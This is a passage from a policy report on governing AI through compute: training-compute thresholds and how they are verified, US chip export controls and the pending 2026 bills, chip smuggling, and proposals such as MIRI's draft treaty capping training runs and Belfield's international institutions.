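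In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, calling the draft a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. The argument that followed was mostly about enforcement. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that evaluators would need no licence and that the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court. He also thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on company security. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. The threshold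 alone is therefore a poor guide to how strict a bill is, because a low threshold can come with weak powers.

A third bill may have better prospects than either. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still preparing it in September, when *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said it was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

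### Who checks the number

Developers calculate and report their own training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check these figures or to detect unreported training runs. The United Kingdom has no compute threshold, because its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers.

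An error in the calculation matters only near the threshold. Outside estimates are usually within a factor of two of the true figure, and Llama would be between 10^25 and 10^26 even if Meta's number were wrong by that much. An undeclared run is more serious, because auditors can examine a company's records only if the regulator knows that the company is covered.

Cloud companies could provide a second source of information. They bill for chip-hours and record how the chips are connected, their power use and their network traffic, all without reading the customer's data. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours, so a provider could add up a customer's hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of that figure. Egan and Heim have proposed such a system.

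Computing hours alone do not show what a customer is doing. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from signals such as power use, network traffic and how busy the processors are. The software was right 95 per cent of the time across ten model designs. But nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work, and it becomes less accurate when customers spread a training run over several providers. Power use by itself is weaker evidence, because a climate simulation can also keep thousands of chips busy for weeks.

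Biden's order directed the Commerce Department to propose two sets of rules for cloud computing. The first would require American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could assist cyberattacks. Until the department chose its own criteria, a model counted if its training used more than 10^26 operations on a cluster that met the hardware test. Foreign companies reselling American cloud services would have to supply the same information. The second set, called know-your-customer rules as in banking, would require those resellers to verify their foreign customers' identities and keep records of their names, addresses, payment details and the internet addresses they connected from.

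The department published draft rules for these checks in January 2024 but had not made them final when Trump revoked the order a year later. Some later accounts wrongly say that the order itself imposed the checks. CSIS notes that the state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, place duties only on model developers, whereas SB 1047, California's failed earlier bill, would also have covered companies that supply compute.

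Even in final form, the federal rules would have informed officials about only some training runs, because they covered foreign customers of American cloud providers. A company that trains on its own chips, as Meta did with Llama, has no cloud provider to report it. The order's separate duty to declare large clusters would have covered such companies, but it ended with the order.

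## Restricting and tracking advanced chips

Compute thresholds don't limit how many chips a developer can buy. Export controls restrict who can get the chips, by requiring government permission, usually a licence, to sell listed goods to certain countries. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep the best AI chips out of China. Their supporters include politicians who want America to win a race with China and many people who would prefer that there were no race.

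### Chip rules since 2022

The Commerce Department's rules of October 2022 applied to chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of the links through which chips in a cluster exchange results. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and the H800, versions of its best chips with slower links, which needed no licence. In October 2023 the department stopped considering link speed, which brought both chips under the rules. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has far less processing power but fast memory, making it better suited to inference than to training.

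A chip exported legally to Malaysia, for example, could still be sent on to China, or stay in Malaysia and run computations for a Chinese customer. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule setting how many AI chips companies could ship to almost every country. Companies could ship freely to 18 close allies, and the near-total ban on China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes stayed in place. The remaining countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, each got a quota for 2025 to 2027.

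The quota was 790 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 working with 16-bit numbers has about 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800 units, so each country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. That is three times the size of the cluster Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B, but a fifteenth of the computing power at Meta's Prometheus site in May 2026. Companies that met security standards could exceed the quotas.

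The rule was the most ambitious attempt by any government to allocate computing power, and exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. On 13 May, before anyone could see whether the rule worked, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it. The administration argued that the rule would burden American companies and insult dozens of friendly countries by putting them in a second tier.

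The new administration was also more willing to allow chip sales to China. Although it began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, it said in July that it would grant them. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. The B200, from Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, is about 2.3 times as fast.

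A Commerce Department rule in January 2026 then eased licensing for sales of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China, according to Lawfare. Officials had normally refused such sales but would now consider them case by case. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under these licences, though it still earned $2.4 billion in its latest quarter from less advanced chips in China.

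### The GAIN AI Act

Members of Congress who opposed this policy tried to overrule it through the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so legislators often attach measures to it that might not pass on their own.

On 2 September 2025 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, submitted the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to that year's bill, as the Congressional Record (2025) shows. The act would require chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before exporting them to China or another adversary. *Jim Banks’ AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders* (2025), an article excerpted by Banks's office, calls this a "right to first refusal". Nvidia replied that American customers were not short of chips, and that the act would restrict competition worldwide to solve a problem that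 did not exist.

The Senate passed the measure, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it. A year later Banks told Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight him. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026) reports that Banks was still promoting the GAIN AI Act at a technology forum in Washington in March 2026.

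### The three bills of December 2026

The defence bill for 2027 contains three measures that go further. Each deals with a different way for Chinese companies to get computing power. Faisal's summary of the negotiated versions gives these terms:

| Bill | What it targets | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Direct sales and remote access | No sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; 30 days for Congress to block licences for other advanced chips |
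| Chip Security Act | Smuggling | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad |
| MATCH Act | Chipmaking in China | Limits on selling and servicing foreign chipmaking tools; 150 days for allies to adopt matching controls |

None of the three was law on 9 December 2026. The House text of the defence bill, the House Rules Committee's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. The next day, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the bill included all three and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. Both chambers still had to vote on the final text, and the president had to sign it.

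The House passed an earlier version of the defence bill by only 216 votes to 212 in July, and Senate Democrats blocked their own chamber's version, in both cases largely because of the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The MATCH Act looked the least secure of the three. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought it was too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027 (IO+, 2026, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*). But the House text released later the same day included it.

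A scandal at Nvidia made the controls much more popular. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, helped divert AI technology to China, but Megaspeed denies this. By 24 November, so many Republicans had joined Democrats in calling for controls that Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* called a veto-proof majority possible.

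The sponsors needed one last approval, from Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. He first backed the bills on 3 December, shortly before he chaired a televised hearing with Huang, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Business Times credits the hearing with increasing support, but Scott had already backed the bills by then. The scandal that prompted the hearing might explain his decision.

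#### Sales and rentals

The AI Overwatch Act was introduced in the House in December 2025, and Banks introduced a Senate version in April 2026 with Warren as his main partner. If it became law in December 2026, its ban on Blackwell-class chips would last until at least June 2028. If training compute for frontier models kept growing about fivefold a year, it would by then be about eleven times its December 2026 level.

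Less advanced chips such as the H200 would remain available under licence. According to Banks's July summary of the bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), the Commerce Department would first have to certify that a sale would not reduce American supply, break existing controls or help unauthorised parties gain remote access. It could not issue blanket approvals. An earlier, harsher version would have cancelled existing licences and refused all new ones until the government produced a new national security strategy, according to Tom's Hardware.

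The 30-day review copies a process that Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, explains that Congress could stop a licence only by enacting a joint resolution within that time. Because the president could veto a resolution against a licence his own administration had approved, opponents would in practice need two-thirds of both chambers. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. The review would force the government to disclose and defend each sale, but the outright bar on Blackwell chips would limit what China can buy much more.

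Renting chips is harder to control because no chips cross a border. In the hearing's opening statements, Scott said Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in places like Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The AI Overwatch Act would extend controls to this kind of use. Enforcing them would require knowing who was renting the chips. The Commerce Department drafted know-your-customer rules for this purpose in 2024 but never finished them.

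#### Chips that have left the country

The Chip Security Act is aimed at chips whose first buyer is, or appears to be, legitimate. Exporters often know little about what happens to chips after delivery. Regular location checks could reveal that a chip had left its declared data centre if the checks are hard to fool, but experts dispute whether they are. The checks would not detect a Chinese customer renting a chip that stayed in place.

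Warren, who supports all three bills, said any chip leaving the United States should carry a tag showing which country it goes to. On 30 November, before Congress acted, Nvidia announced that it would require customers outside the United States whose main business is renting out AI chips to install software that can track processors for American government audits. Nvidia can change this policy whenever it likes, though, and it would be monitoring its own paying customers.

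#### The machines that make chips

If Chinese factories could make enough good chips, bans on Nvidia's chips would matter much less. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, so the MATCH Act is mainly about the older lithography systems that Chinese foundries still buy from ASML, along with other equipment from companies such as Japan's Tokyo Electron.

Restrictions on servicing could have faster effects than restrictions on sales. Lithography machines need maintenance and spare parts, so an American servicing ban could limit production on machines already in China. The original bill contained such a ban, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that as much as $9 billion of ASML's sales was at risk. Negotiators later softened the ban to let ASML service restricted tools in China with American permission.

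Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the Dutch government still considers this kind of reach over a Dutch company unacceptable between partners. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and the Dutch trade minister planned to lobby against the bill in Washington in the second week of December. The United States needs the Netherlands and Japan to cooperate because some of the most important companies in the supply chain are not American, and the MATCH Act's 150-day deadline puts pressure on both countries.

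### Military advantage

China hawks, meaning politicians and analysts who favour a hard line towards Beijing, see chip controls mainly as a way to preserve an American lead. In a statement released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Banks says the United States is in an "AI arms race" whose outcome will determine which country is militarily superior. Representative Keith Self, a Republican, says the chips used to train frontier models can also run military targeting, mass surveillance and cyberattacks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published his remarks with those of other supporters.

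A *New York Times* investigation in June 2026, cited by Talking Points Memo, found that China's army had been openly seeking Nvidia's products since 2019. Huang has called worries about military use overblown. Neither claim shows how much difference a ban would make, because many military systems need few chips, or chips well below the controlled level. Ukrainian investigators found a small Nvidia computer in a Russian cruise missile in 2026, and Nvidia said such computers were available on resale markets. Export controls are much more likely to limit very large clusters than to keep single processors out of weapons.

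Some supporters are less comfortable with the economic motive. Wilkins (2026), in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, argues that "national security" is largely a cover for protecting American economic dominance. He quotes a 2025 congressional report which found that Washington had sought to sustain its lead in chips and AI "while slowing China's development of competitive capabilities". He is right that economic rivalry is part of the policy, and many of its sponsors say so openly, but this does not negate the military motive.

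### Buying time

Safety advocates often support the same controls because they expect a lead in AI to let developers be more cautious. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that denying chips and chipmaking tools to autocracies would give democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully while staying ahead. Without a lead, any American company that paused to test a dangerous model would worry that a Chinese rival was about to overtake it.

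Controls might also make a later agreement easier to verify. Inspectors under the draft treaty on superintelligence, for example, could check only the chips they could find. If exporters recorded the location of every advanced chip from now on, negotiators would have a partial inventory. It would omit chips smuggled into China or made there in secret.

These arguments have led hawks and AI safety advocates to work together. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, backed Banks's GAIN AI Act in 2025. Some of the research hawks use also comes from institutions that effective altruists have funded.

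### Nvidia's objection

Huang has long argued that the controls will defeat their own purpose. If Nvidia cannot sell in China, the world's largest semiconductor market, Chinese chipmakers will take its customers and use the revenue to improve chips that can already do much of what Nvidia's can. Chinese developers will then write their software for those chips, and the United States will lose any influence it gained by supplying them.

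Nvidia earns money from selling chips, which is a good reason to check the argument, but part of it is plausible. A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips has a stronger reason to put up with the faults of Huawei's, and the company's complaints help Huawei fix them.

The argument depends on two further claims, and the evidence for both is weaker. The first is that China would stay dependent on American chips if America kept selling them. In August 2025, when Nvidia was again allowed to sell the H20, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid it. China's government wants a domestic chip industry whatever America decides, and American sales would supply Chinese developers with computing power while that industry grows. The second claim is that Chinese factories can soon make up for the missing American chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told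 Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and Chinese foundries still lack EUV machines. Production has probably grown since then. If it grows fast enough, Huang will be right about the long run, even if the controls work for several years.

### Smuggling

*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang said at the December hearing, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted. Nvidia says it did not knowingly sell to companies that diverted chips, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

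AI chips have been smuggled into China, but how many is much less certain. The best-known estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that has received grants from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder associated with EA. Its researchers estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The central estimate would be enough for eight clusters of the size Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B, while the low end would not be enough for one. Court cases can establish only a minimum. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a single network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

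Opponents of the controls cite these figures as proof that controls fail, while supporters cite them to call for better enforcement. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) argues that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China. Smuggling still raises costs, and smuggled chips come without the manufacturer's normal support. Even on the central estimate, China got far fewer chips through smuggling than it would probably have bought in an open market.

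### How far behind China is

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The estimate compares released models, so it is weak evidence about models that developers in either country have not released.

Export controls may account for some of the lag, but nobody has shown how much. The United States also has more capital and most of the largest cloud companies. Chinese developers trained some of their best-known models on chips they had bought legally. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the formula C = 6ND the run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute used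 to train Llama 3.1-405B, released five months earlier. DeepSeek reported that V3 did better than Llama on most of its tests.

This looks like a serious failure of the 2022 rules, and their drafting was partly to blame, because Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with them. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. The controls seem to have made each advance harder for Chinese developers without preventing them from following closely. A lag of several months is much shorter than the hawks want, and it gives the safety advocates little time.

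### Winning a race or slowing it

The supporters agree that China should not get the chips but disagree about where they should go instead. Manufacturers have been selling nearly all the advanced AI chips they can make, so a chip that China cannot buy will usually go to another buyer, often an American developer. The GAIN AI Act would have written a preference for American buyers into law. Such a rule can widen America's lead, but it does not reduce the total computing power used for AI, and it may speed up the leading companies.

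The AI Overwatch Act has the same emphasis. It would speed up exports to allies for trusted American companies, according to FDD Action (2026), and Banks's July version would have the government write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". Representative Brian Mast, who introduced the House bill, says keeping American chips from China would let the United States "advance ourselves more ahead", in remarks reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Safety advocates who want American companies to use that lead to proceed more cautiously would need a further law, or an agreement among the companies, to make them slow down. None of the three bills includes such a measure. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also compete with each other, so a company that paused could lose ground to the others even with export controls in place.

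Warren told the December hearing that the country must "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence", and that China's military should not get American technology whatever one thinks of regulation. Her position is consistent if domestic rules follow, but without them the export controls will have served only the people who want to win the AI race.

The two groups would also want different things from a negotiation with China. Senate Democrats pressed Trump over export controls when he met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, as Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports. Many hawks fear that a president will trade the controls away. Someone who wants a joint limit on AI development might be glad to trade them if China accepted inspections in return. Scott wants to shut out Chinese buyers permanently, which would leave American negotiators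 with nothing to offer. China would also have little reason to accept a shared limit on training if it believed the limit was meant to keep it behind the United States.

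## International limits on the size of training runs

A compute cap would limit the computing power that anyone in the world could use to train a model. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, published a detailed proposal for one in November 2025. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would stop progress, possibly for decades, towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

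Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to learn how to control a superintelligence before someone builds one, and that an uncontrolled one would plausibly kill everyone. They argue that the risk is too high even if this outcome is uncertain, because many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 per cent, far above the risk governments accept from nuclear power. They want a global halt because they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause. Even a joint American and Chinese pause would probably gain only a couple of years unless the two countries enforced it elsewhere.

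### The limits

The draft has separate limits for new models, existing models and chips:

| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
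| Keeping AI chips together | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Registered and kept at a monitored site |

Training Llama 3.1-405B took about 38 times as much computation as the proposed limit on new training runs would allow. Even Qwen3-8B, which can run on a single AI chip, took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train and would be illegal to train again. Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the scale of frontier models because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because better methods will make future models of any given size more capable.

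People could keep using existing models, since nobody can recall weights that are already public. They could also train those models further, using up to 10^23 FLOP. By the formula C = 6ND, that limit would allow about 41 billion tokens of new training for Llama 3.1-405B, compared with the 15.6 trillion that Meta originally used.

A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, so a Chinese official could stop a fairly small training run in California and an American official could stop one in Beijing. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

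### Why a training limit needs a chip register

A government cannot enforce a limit on training without knowing where the chips are. Member countries would have 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Large data centres could stay in place under private ownership, with inspectors monitoring them. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

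The figure of 16 is low enough to make illegal training very slow. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so 16 of them at 40 per cent utilisation perform

16 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s

At that speed, 10^24 operations take about 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or five years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent utilisation. The same chips could pass 10^22 operations in 18 days, or in about a week on their assumptions, so an owner of 16 chips could evade the reporting rule quite easily. Scher and colleagues tolerate this because models of that size have so far appeared harmless.

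Larger hidden clusters are a more serious problem. The times below again assume 40 per cent utilisation, and the last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how easily governments could find a data centre of each size:

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to match Llama 3.1-405B | Finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 30 years | Possibly quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 3 years | Unclear |
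| 10,000 | 3 days | 16 weeks | Probably fairly easy |

A violator with 1,000 hidden chips could break the ban within a month, but would need three years to train a model the size of one that Meta released in 2024. The register could therefore omit some small clusters and still keep violators well behind the frontier, as long as training methods did not improve much.

The draft would also have inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a registered site. It would bar sales to countries outside the agreement, which would give any country that wanted advanced chips a strong reason to join.

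If one member suspected another of hiding a data centre, it could ask for a "challenge inspection", and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But an executive council, initially just the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence services, and both would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

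After sanctions and other peaceful measures, any member with credible evidence of a violation could take "protective actions" as a last resort, including sabotaging computers and destroying AI hardware by military force. This threat might deter a small country, but acting on it against the United States or China, the two countries with the most AI chips to hide, would risk war between nuclear powers.

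### Limits on research

Better training methods would gradually make the cap ineffective. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for three years, a developer could match a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP to train with about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could perform in ten weeks. Governments would have to keep lowering both the training limit and the size of cluster they monitored, and would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers.

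A cap might slow this research by itself, since researchers need chips for their experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested the idea on 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and DeepSeek had used in the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 model families. Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft treaty, used the paper that introduced each innovation to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many innovations would have been possible under various caps.

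Even very tight caps would have ruled out only about half. One cap limited total operations to the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Another limited researchers to the speed of eight H100s, half of what the draft treaty would let people own without monitoring. The experiments for the Transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight older chips. One H100 at 40 per cent utilisation could repeat them in just over a day.

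The study's weaknesses could make it understate or overstate how much a cap on compute would slow research. Published papers usually leave out failed experiments, so researchers used more compute than Barnett could count, but researchers with fewer chips would probably waste less. The study also covers only pre-training, leaves out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI, and counts every innovation equally, although the Transformer alone was worth about two years of ordinary progress by one estimate. The compute behind new innovations has been growing by about 2.5 times a year, so caps could slow future research more than they would have slowed past research. Still, the finding is strong enough to suggest that a cap on compute alone would be inadequate for a halt lasting decades. It also suggests that export controls will do little to slow Chinese research into better methods.

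The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient ways of training general-purpose models, methods for training across many small sites, better AI chips and better ways of making them. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors inside some organisations. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only approved techniques.

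Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. One or two people with an idea and an ordinary computer would be much harder to notice than a data centre. The strongest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about making nuclear weapons as restricted from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule is compatible with free speech. The rule would be much harder to apply to AI, whose main results are already in textbooks.

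The rest of the draft would be less effective without these controls on research. A cap would still gain time, but by the authors' own figures it would become steadily weaker.

### Keeping the option open

Few governments would accept all this today. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues more modestly that governments should preserve their ability to restrain AI in case they later decide to. He identifies 15 ways they could lose that ability and classes only four as reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and governments' refusal to accept inspections. He considers continued progress in training methods almost impossible to reverse.

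A frontier model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Developers also make many copies during training, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch every small cluster that could run it. Barnett therefore wants governments to be able to act before anyone trains such a model, including one that is dangerous mainly because it can do AI research.

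This last category matters a great deal for the draft treaty, which allows people to keep running existing models. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that was safe because those models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research substantially. Models have improved a lot since then, and Barnett lists the companies' race to automate AI research among the trends that could soon make restraint impossible. A government that signed the draft now would have to reconsider whether it was still safe to let people run existing models.

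For now, Barnett recommends measures much milder than a halt. He wants governments to locate existing chips, keep chipmaking in few countries, require companies to report what their models can do, and begin exchanging information with rivals. He also suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and giving them access through the cloud instead. Barnett describes the costs as relatively small, which may be true for governments, but a small company that wants its own hardware would disagree.

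Barnett admits that nobody can identify in advance when it will be too late to limit training runs, and concludes that governments should act early. That uncertainty is a reasonable argument for cheap measures such as counting chips, but a much weaker one for an immediate ban, because it would justify a ban at almost any time.

### The price of a halt

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI, impose costs on industry and investors, and end America's lead. They try to limit these losses by allowing inference on existing models and encouraging specialised work in fields such as drug discovery and climate modelling. These exceptions would preserve many of the benefits, but part of a general model's value is that it helps with tasks its developer never planned for, and a list of approved uses cannot cover those. People would also die if new medicines were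 delayed by decades.

For someone who believes there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone will die, even these losses are clearly worth accepting if the agreement works. Someone who thinks the danger is remote would be giving up large and fairly certain benefits for very little. The authors themselves raise the possibility that the agreement could fail and leave a secret government project ahead of everyone else.

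They also concede that governments could abuse the power to monitor data centres and researchers, but argue that without a halt, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is near and someone could control it, while the monitoring would begin at once whether or not those conditions hold.

### Belfield's milder institutions

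In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes four institutions that would let frontier training continue under international control. The proposal draws on the history of nuclear energy.

First, under national regulation, developers would notify their government before a frontier training run and might eventually need its approval. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would set common standards, check compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. Finally, the United States and its allies would form a partnership with companies to carry out frontier training runs in secure facilities.

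Belfield takes 10^26 FLOP as the usual threshold for extra scrutiny and expects it to rise, so that it always covers only a few systems. The MIRI draft would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of that threshold, and its limit may have to fall over time. Belfield describes a possible run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, 200,000 times the MIRI limit, that his proposed institutions would supervise.

Belfield and Scher and colleagues disagree mainly about whether anyone could tell that such a run was safe enough. Belfield relies on risk assessments before training and independent tests during and after it. Scher and colleagues reply that no regulator or standards body knows how to make a superintelligence share human values, so its approval would not mean much. Belfield's approach keeps far more of the benefits if tests can reveal dangerous abilities early, but if they can't, his agency might approve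 a run that ends in disaster.

Belfield also expects the agency to start without China, because of hostility between China and the United States, Chinese anger at chip controls and Western fear of spying. Allies could agree on such an agency more easily than on the MIRI draft, but it would have no inspectors in China, which has the closest competitors to American developers. The IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its model for inspections, and Belfield thinks his institutions may take years or decades to build. That could be too slow if Barnett is right about how fast the options are disappearing.

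### The slowdown debate of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI. According to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he warned that humans could lose control of AI systems and called for international cooperation. He also wanted AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, and said Anthropic would do this whatever its rivals did. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said they shared his concerns. Amodei asked for a slowdown, which is much less than the halt MIRI wants.

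President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He said the warnings were exaggerated, blamed unnamed "negative forces", and added that "whoever wins AI, wins". CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reports that a day later he said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States.

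Johnson's objection is a good one against a pause by the United States alone, but the MIRI draft would bind China too. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the executives to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and suggested that they were worried about being sued. Even if they were, their warnings could still be true. A company can pause without anyone's permission, but one that does so alone may lose its place to a competitor, which is why people who want a slowdown ask governments to coordinate it.

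Two weeks later Trump received President Xi Jinping in Washington. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese version said "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the phrase does not mean the leaders discussed the kind of system MIRI wants to ban.

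*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the regular contacts were worthwhile. Xi said AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), but that is a much weaker commitment than letting American inspectors into Chinese data centres. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their agreement in stages, starting with confidence-building measures, and a working incident channel could be one of these.

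## How effective altruists organised the advocacy

Several people who wrote the main proposals for compute governance published early versions on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, before the United States first restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. The forum's *Compute governance* topic page lists research ideas that Markus Anderljung posted in June 2021, a series by Lennart Heim from that autumn, and an August 2022 piece by Haydn Belfield on chips and competition law. Over the next few years, donors from the movement paid for research on compute governance, for courses and fellowships that brought people into the field, and for some of the lobbying.

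### From forum posts to research institutes

Heim, an electrical engineer, wanted to find out whether AI policy research suited him. He spent about 300 hours on his series, *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), through a Stanford programme on threats to human survival. One of his two mentors worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and the other at a company developing computer hardware.

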